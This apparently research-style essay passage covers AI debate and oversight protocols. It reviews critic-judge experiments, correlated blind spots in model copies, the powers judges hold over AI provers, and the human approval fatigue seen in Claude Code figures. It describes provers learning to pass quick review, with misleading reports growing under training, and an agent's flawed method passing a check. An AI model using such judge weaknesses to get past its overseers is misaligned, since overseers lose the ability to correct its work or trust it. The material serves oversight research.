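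| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

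The gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that as the safer estimate. The critic made no clear difference in the last two pairings, and the judges in those pairings checked less when the critic was present.

Some of the judges' mistakes on the puzzles resemble the effect of a monopoly on proposals. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver must infer the rule. Judges who endorsed a wrong solution had mostly adopted the solver's view of the puzzle. When the critic helped, it gave the judge a different rule to consider or pointed to a grid that the solver's rule didn't fit. So a critic can introduce an alternative explanation without submitting an alternative answer.

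On the coding task with the Qwen3.5-122B solver, Elasky and colleagues replaced the single system arguing alone with two that worked independently, but the two still fell short of debate. They attribute this to the lack of an independent check on the answers. Letting the solver and critic continue arguing didn't help either, since the critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the improvement.

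Because only correctness counted, the critic had no reason to mention a correct program with a cheaper supplier.

### Two copies of one model

In both studies, the same model played both sides. Irving and colleagues recommend this because if one side is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute, and two copies of one model are equally strong. But the copies have also learned from the same data, so if one has never come across something, the other probably hasn't either.

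A second system helps less when it tends to overlook the same options as the first. Suppose each system misses the best option with probability *p*, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Both miss it with probability *p*<sup>2</sup> + *rp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 30%, two unrelated systems both miss the best option 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, they both miss it about 26% of the time, so the second system hardly improves on the first. With a correlation of 1, they both miss it 30% of the time, the same as one system alone.

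Neither study measured this correlation. Elasky and colleagues do show that one copy of a model can catch another's errors. Their models solved 60 to 74% of the problems but judged 76 to 91% of solutions correctly, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. But a copy has nothing to check when the other omits something. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly accepted a bad solution rather than invented a fault in a good one, which is also what a shared blind spot would look like.

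Copies may also fail to disagree. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise settle on the same position and only word it differently. That requirement kept the debates going, but a rival that competes only because it was assigned a side isn't free to choose what it proposes.

In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it works. This would help with options that a system considers but does not mention. If Alice considered Hawaii and decided not to mention it, Bob might be able to find out, but he would not learn about a destination that neither of them had considered.

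Using different models for the two sides should lower the correlation, but the stronger model may then be able to mislead the judge without an effective reply. The closest evidence concerns judges rather than debaters. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels that mixed five models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in single-model panels. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied invented personalities, so the gain may not be due entirely to the different models.

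Researchers could test debaters directly with the holiday question. A judge would first rank 50 destinations. Then one system, two copies of it, or two different models would make proposals, each free to name any place on the list. Comparing how highly the judge had ranked the best place named in each setup would show how much a rival adds.

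## Which further powers give a judge more than a veto

A rival prover gives the judge more to choose from, but the judge still has to wait for others to make proposals. Institutions that control decisions usually have other powers. A parliament can amend a bill, and a company's board can dismiss the chief executive. A judge of AI systems could have similar powers, and each would take some control from the prover or the protocol designer.

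In the merging example, the judge wants the company to merge 50% of its pull requests unread, the system earns most at 90%, and the rate falls back to 20% if the judge rejects the system's proposal. A judge who can only accept or reject ends up with 80%.

| Added power | One way to use it | Result | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept or reject | 80 | Nobody |
| Asking one's own question | Ask which figure is best by the judge's standard | 50 | Designer and prover |
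| Demanding alternatives | Require one proposal from each quarter of the scale | 75 | Prover |
| Amending | Change 80 to 50 | 50 | Prover |
| Improving the fallback | Raise it from 20 to 45 | 55 | Prover |
| Changing the rules | Reward a second system for beating the first | 50 | Designer |
| Replacing the prover | Switch to a system that earns most at 60 | 60 | Prover |
| Rewarding the prover | Train it on marks that peak at 50 | Close to 50 | Prover |

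The example makes several of these powers look more useful than they are, because the judge knows exactly what the ideal is and can express it as a number. A judge reviewing a contract or a program may not know what to ask for.

### Asking the question

A judge who writes the question does a job that usually falls to the designer. Making the question precise takes work, but it leaves the prover less to decide.

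*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. The team disagreed about whether to give the agent a short prompt with only the goal, the data and the desired output, or a long one that added intermediate steps and advice on handling the files. The supervisor worried that a long prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Similarly, a judge who tries to leave nothing to the prover may end up doing much of the prover's work.

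According to *The Origins of Supreme Court Question Selection* (Johnson 2022), the US Supreme Court gained the power to choose its questions without Congress clearly granting it. For most of the nineteenth century, the Court had to hear any appeal that met the procedural requirements, and it had to review the whole record. In 1925, Congress let it turn down many more cases. The justices had lobbied for this change and had promised to still consider the whole of any case they took.

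Less than three years later, in *Olmstead v. United States*, the justices agreed to hear only part of a case. Federal officers had tapped the phones of a group of bootleggers without a warrant. The defendants said this violated the Constitution, and at least one of them also argued that the recordings were inadmissible because Washington state law banned such taps. The Court took only the constitutional question, and the government won five to four. Justice Holmes wasn't prepared to accept the constitutional argument but would have ruled for the defendants because the evidence was obtained illegally. The majority said it discussed the argument about illegally obtained evidence only because the dissenters had raised it.

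Later, the justices began to write their own questions. In *Gideon v. Wainwright*, on poor defendants' right to a lawyer, they added the question of whether to reconsider an earlier ruling. In *Citizens United*, on political spending by corporations, Justice Stevens objected that no party had asked the majority to reconsider earlier rulings, and wrote that it would be more accurate to say "we have asked ourselves" to do so.

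Johnson denies that a court's power to veto a whole case extends to refusing part of one, because he thinks a court may answer a question only as part of its duty to decide the case that raises it. He argues that question selection pulls the Court into politics and endangers its legitimacy. In a later article, *The Active Vices* (2023), he reports that the practice strongly correlates with narrow majorities.

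If he is right, choosing the question can give a judge more control but less authority. The losing side can more easily accept a ruling from a judge who didn't choose the question. This is also a reason to respect party presentation, the rule that courts decide the questions the parties bring them.

An AI protocol could reduce the problem by letting judges add questions but not drop any. If a judge adds a question about supplier costs, the prover has to answer that too. The danger in *Olmstead* came from the question that the Court left out, and dropping the question about the library version could likewise let a known fault through.

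### Alternatives and amendments

A judge gains little by demanding alternatives if the same prover writes them all. If the judge in the merging example asks for three figures, the system can offer 80, 85 and 90, and the judge will take 80. If the system has to offer one figure from each quarter of the scale, it can choose 25 and 75 from the two middle quarters. Both are 25 points from the judge's ideal of 50, so the system can still get 75. With ten bands, the system can get only 60, but the judge has to read ten proposals.

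Programs and contracts have no scale that anyone can divide into bands. A prover told to submit three different designs could vary the layout but use the same supplier in all three. So someone other than the prover needs to say which differences matter.

The power to amend takes more control from the prover, because the judge no longer depends on what the prover chose to offer. But the soundness guarantee applies only to the claim that went through the protocol. If a judge rewrites clause 12 of a contract, the proof that the old draft was acceptable doesn't cover the new draft, where clause 12 may now contradict clause 40. The judge can send the amended contract back through the protocol, which requires another review, or rely on their own reading.

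Changing the rules causes a similar difficulty. A judge who finds the debates tedious and cuts the number of rounds may lose the guarantee without noticing. Judges could also favour one side by changing the rules halfway through a debate. Limiting changes to later debates would help prevent such favouritism, but preserving the guarantee takes the same mathematical skill as designing the original rules.

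### Formal and real authority

To amend a proposal well, a judge has to know of a better alternative. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a model around that requirement in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a principal (she) employs an agent (he) to look for a project. Each of them may or may not discover which projects are worth doing. Suppose she finds her own preferred project 20% of the time and he finds his 90% of the time, independently. She has the right to decide in every case:

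- In 20% of cases she knows what she wants and chooses it.
- In 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) only he has found a project, and she approves it.
- In the remaining 8% neither has found anything, and nothing happens.

She approves his project because choosing blindly could leave her with something worse than no project, while his choice is usually of some use to her. He therefore has real authority in 72% of cases, though he has no formal right to decide.

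If she also gave him the formal right, and both kept finding projects as often as before, he would choose in 90% of cases. Her right to overrule him matters only in the 18% of cases where both have found a project, and only if their favourites differ.

How much she loses from this depends on how closely their aims agree. Let *B* be what she gains from her favourite project. If his favourite gives her half as much on average, she can expect 0.2*B* + 0.72 × 0.5*B*, or 0.56*B*, before subtracting the effort of her own search. If it gives her 90% as much, she can expect about 0.85*B*, and if it gives her 10%, only 0.27*B*. He makes 72% of the decisions in all three cases.

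A sound protocol would let her verify what his project is worth to her. Aghion and Tirole call such information "hard", and call information "soft" if she can only treat it as a suggestion. In their basic model, whether the information is hard or soft doesn't affect who decides, because she approves his project either way. But they note in a footnote that if some projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until he discloses evidence that rules those out. Verification then protects her from harm, but he still chooses among the harmless projects.

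So soundness helps her check his project but doesn't help her find her own. To gain real authority, she has to find her own project more than 20% of the time. If she found one 60% of the time, he would decide only 36% of cases, provided he kept searching as hard. Aghion and Tirole expect him to search less, because his gain from searching is proportional to the chance that she has no project of her own, which would fall from 80% to 40%. They therefore see an advantage in a principal who is too busy to interfere much. An AI system may not get discouraged like an employee, but if it is rewarded only for proposals that people adopt, overruling it often weakens its training to find good ones.

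### Boards that can dismiss the managers

A company's board mostly considers what other people propose, but it has more than a veto. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps. Managers initiate proposals and implement them, while the board ratifies the proposals and monitors the results. Monitoring includes giving rewards, and boards can "hire, fire, and compensate" the top managers. Fama and Jensen argue that separating the managers' steps from the board's helps explain how organisations survive when their managers bear little of the financial loss from bad decisions.

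A board can fire a manager even if it approved each of the manager's plans because they were slightly better than doing nothing. It can judge the whole record, including opportunities the manager never raised, and compare it with what a rival might have done. A judge who rules on one AI proposal at a time can't do this. In the merging example, the judge accepts 80 because 20 is no better. Someone who could replace the system would ask whether another system would have proposed 60.

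Boards also depend on the people they supervise. Fama and Jensen think it natural that managers, who know the business best, are often the most influential board members and nominate the outside members when the company is running well. They expect outside directors to protect their own reputations as experts, and shareholders' last resort is a takeover by another company. An AI system that helped select or train its own judges would have the managers' advantage without facing a takeover.

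Fama and Jensen describe a simpler power in mutual funds, whose investors can withdraw their money on demand. Each withdrawal takes assets away from the managers, and the investor doesn't have to persuade anyone else. A company could likewise let each of its teams stop using an AI system. How much power this gives a team depends on what it would use instead. Switching to the next version may change little if the developer trained it the same way.

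### Verdicts as a training reward

When verdicts serve as training rewards, the judge can help change the existing prover, whereas someone who dismisses a manager has to find another.

Ordinary vetoes influence later proposals too. Legislators may drop a clause they expect the president to veto, but they still want it and can try again under the next president. Training can change what a system tends to propose even when nobody is threatening to reject its proposals.

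The judge also risks much less by refusing in training. If the judge in the merging example turns down a real proposal of 80%, the company stays at 20%. In training, a "no" only lowers the system's reward, so the judge can reject 80%, 70% and 60% and hold out for 50%. The voters in Oregon couldn't do that without risking their schools. Reward can therefore remove the threat of the fallback, which was the main source of the proposer's power.

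But the judge has to apply the right standard. If the judge is told to accept anything at least as good as the current arrangement, 50 and 80 earn the same reward, so training gives the system no reason to prefer 50. A judge who grades proposals, or picks the better of two, can convey much more than one who only accepts or rejects. The designer usually decides which kind of verdict to collect.

Simple arithmetic shows how much influence accept-or-reject verdicts can have. A common form of training rewards the system but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, the probability of each output is proportional to its original probability multiplied by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>, where *r* is the output's average reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

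Suppose a coding system writes a feature with an expensive supplier 90% of the time and a cheaper one 10% of the time. The judge accepts 40% of the expensive versions and 60% of the cheaper ones, and each acceptance earns a reward of 1. With *β* = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the cheaper version by *e*<sup>4</sup>, about 55, so the system now uses the cheaper supplier 86% of the time. The judge has largely changed what the system proposes just by accepting and rejecting.

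The designer still sets *β*. At 0.2, the same verdicts raise the cheaper supplier's share from 10% only to 23%.

Reward also can't increase how often the system proposes an option if it never proposes that option at all. If the system originally proposes a third supplier once in ten million attempts, a 55-fold increase still leaves that proposal very rare, and a short training run may never produce it for the judge to reward. Someone has to introduce the option first, perhaps by writing an example for the system to learn from. A judge who is free to write such examples can propose options as well as reward them.

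### When the prover learns the judge

The same multiplication amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose 10% of a system's original reports are misleading, and the judge accepts 50% of those but only 40% of the plain ones. With *β* = 0.05, the misleading share rises to 45%. The judge has shaped the later reports without controlling them. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs without a critic, the system's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

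A rising acceptance rate could therefore mean that the prover has learned what the judge wants, or only what the judge fails to notice. To tell these apart, someone could take a sample of accepted proposals and give the judge a whole day on each. If quick acceptances rise from 50% to 90% during training and approvals after a day's study rise nearly as much, the judge has real influence. If approvals after study rise only to 55%, the prover has mostly learned how to pass a quick review. (This works only for faults that a day's study would reveal.)

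Reward can shift real authority to the prover even when the judge makes no mistakes. Aghion and Tirole show that paying the agent for results makes him more likely to find a project but gives the principal less reason to look for her own. If a project she finds herself is worth *B* to her, her gain from finding it is *B* minus what she could expect from relying on him. If he finds a project 90% of the time and it gives her half of *B*, that gain is 0.55*B*. If training raises the value of his projects to her to 95% of *B*, her gain drops to about 0.15*B*, so she will probably search less.

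If the reward is large enough, the agent always recommends the project the principal would have chosen. He then makes most of the decisions, and she gets what she wants from them. This works well for her as long as his aims stay the same. If they change after she has stopped looking for projects herself, she may not notice, because she has none to compare with his.

### How much a person can check

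All these powers take time to use. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who supervises more agents learns less about each one's work, and urgency makes her more likely to approve without much checking. If her chance of knowing enough to decide for herself fell from 20% to 5%, the share of decisions the agent effectively makes would rise from 72% to about 86%.

Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, provides some evidence about people who approve an AI agent's actions. It has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which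 people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer has real authority. If only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 99% of them. Aghion and Tirole list how often a superior overrules an agent as one measure of real authority, but they add that the count needs correcting because an agent who expects a refusal may withhold the proposal.

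Showing people commands that they ought to refuse is more revealing. According to Anthropic figures reported on the blog of Hyrax, a software vendor, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was defending its decision to make automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in the classifier doing better. Even so, people who miss more than four out of five dangerous commands have very little real authority over them.

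The decline during a session also conflicts with the soundness theorems' assumption that a person's answer to each question is fixed. In the MNIST test by Guan and colleagues, a program gave the verifier about 76 answers for each claim. If a person had to give them and tired as quickly as the testers did, the last 20 might be much worse than the first 20. Judging digits is a different task from approving commands, so whether people would tire the same way needs its own test.

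Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. It attributes this to developers reading plans carefully but clicking through individual requests by reflex. Plans may also contain more to object to, and rejecting one may be an easy way to ask for a revision. Either way, people seem to use their power to reject far more when a proposal sets the direction of the work than when it is one step in a long series. A company with limited reviewing time might therefore do better to use it on plans, as long as something else checks dangerous commands.

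Checking finished work can take even longer. Passi and Singh discuss a test in which five cooperating AI agents had to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record was 7,230 words long. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes half an hour, so a person responsible for ten such tasks an hour could not keep up.

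A judge who checks only the answer can miss a flawed method. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the permitted margin and passed. A judge asked only whether the figure was close enough would have been right to accept it, but the scientists also needed to know whether the method was valid.

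Passi and Singh conclude that companies must specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records, demand a rerun or contest its output, and give those people time and training. Otherwise the person who clicks "approve" may get the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a scientific laboratory, where the standards for proper method are unusually clear, so oversight may be harder in places without such clear standards.

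### Who sets the research priorities

The same division of work can arise in an AI laboratory that lets AI systems do much of its research and says that people still set the priorities.

That statement would describe formal authority. It would be true whether people set every priority by choosing from a list that an AI system wrote, or started with a problem of their own and used the system only to work on it. The share of the work that AI systems lead wouldn't distinguish these cases either, since a system can lead the work on a question that a person chose.

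A laboratory could publish more useful figures, such as how many of its projects began with an idea that no AI system had suggested, and how often its researchers stopped a project that a system had recommended continuing. It could also ask some researchers to write down their priorities before they see the system's list, then check how many of those priorities they keep after seeing it.
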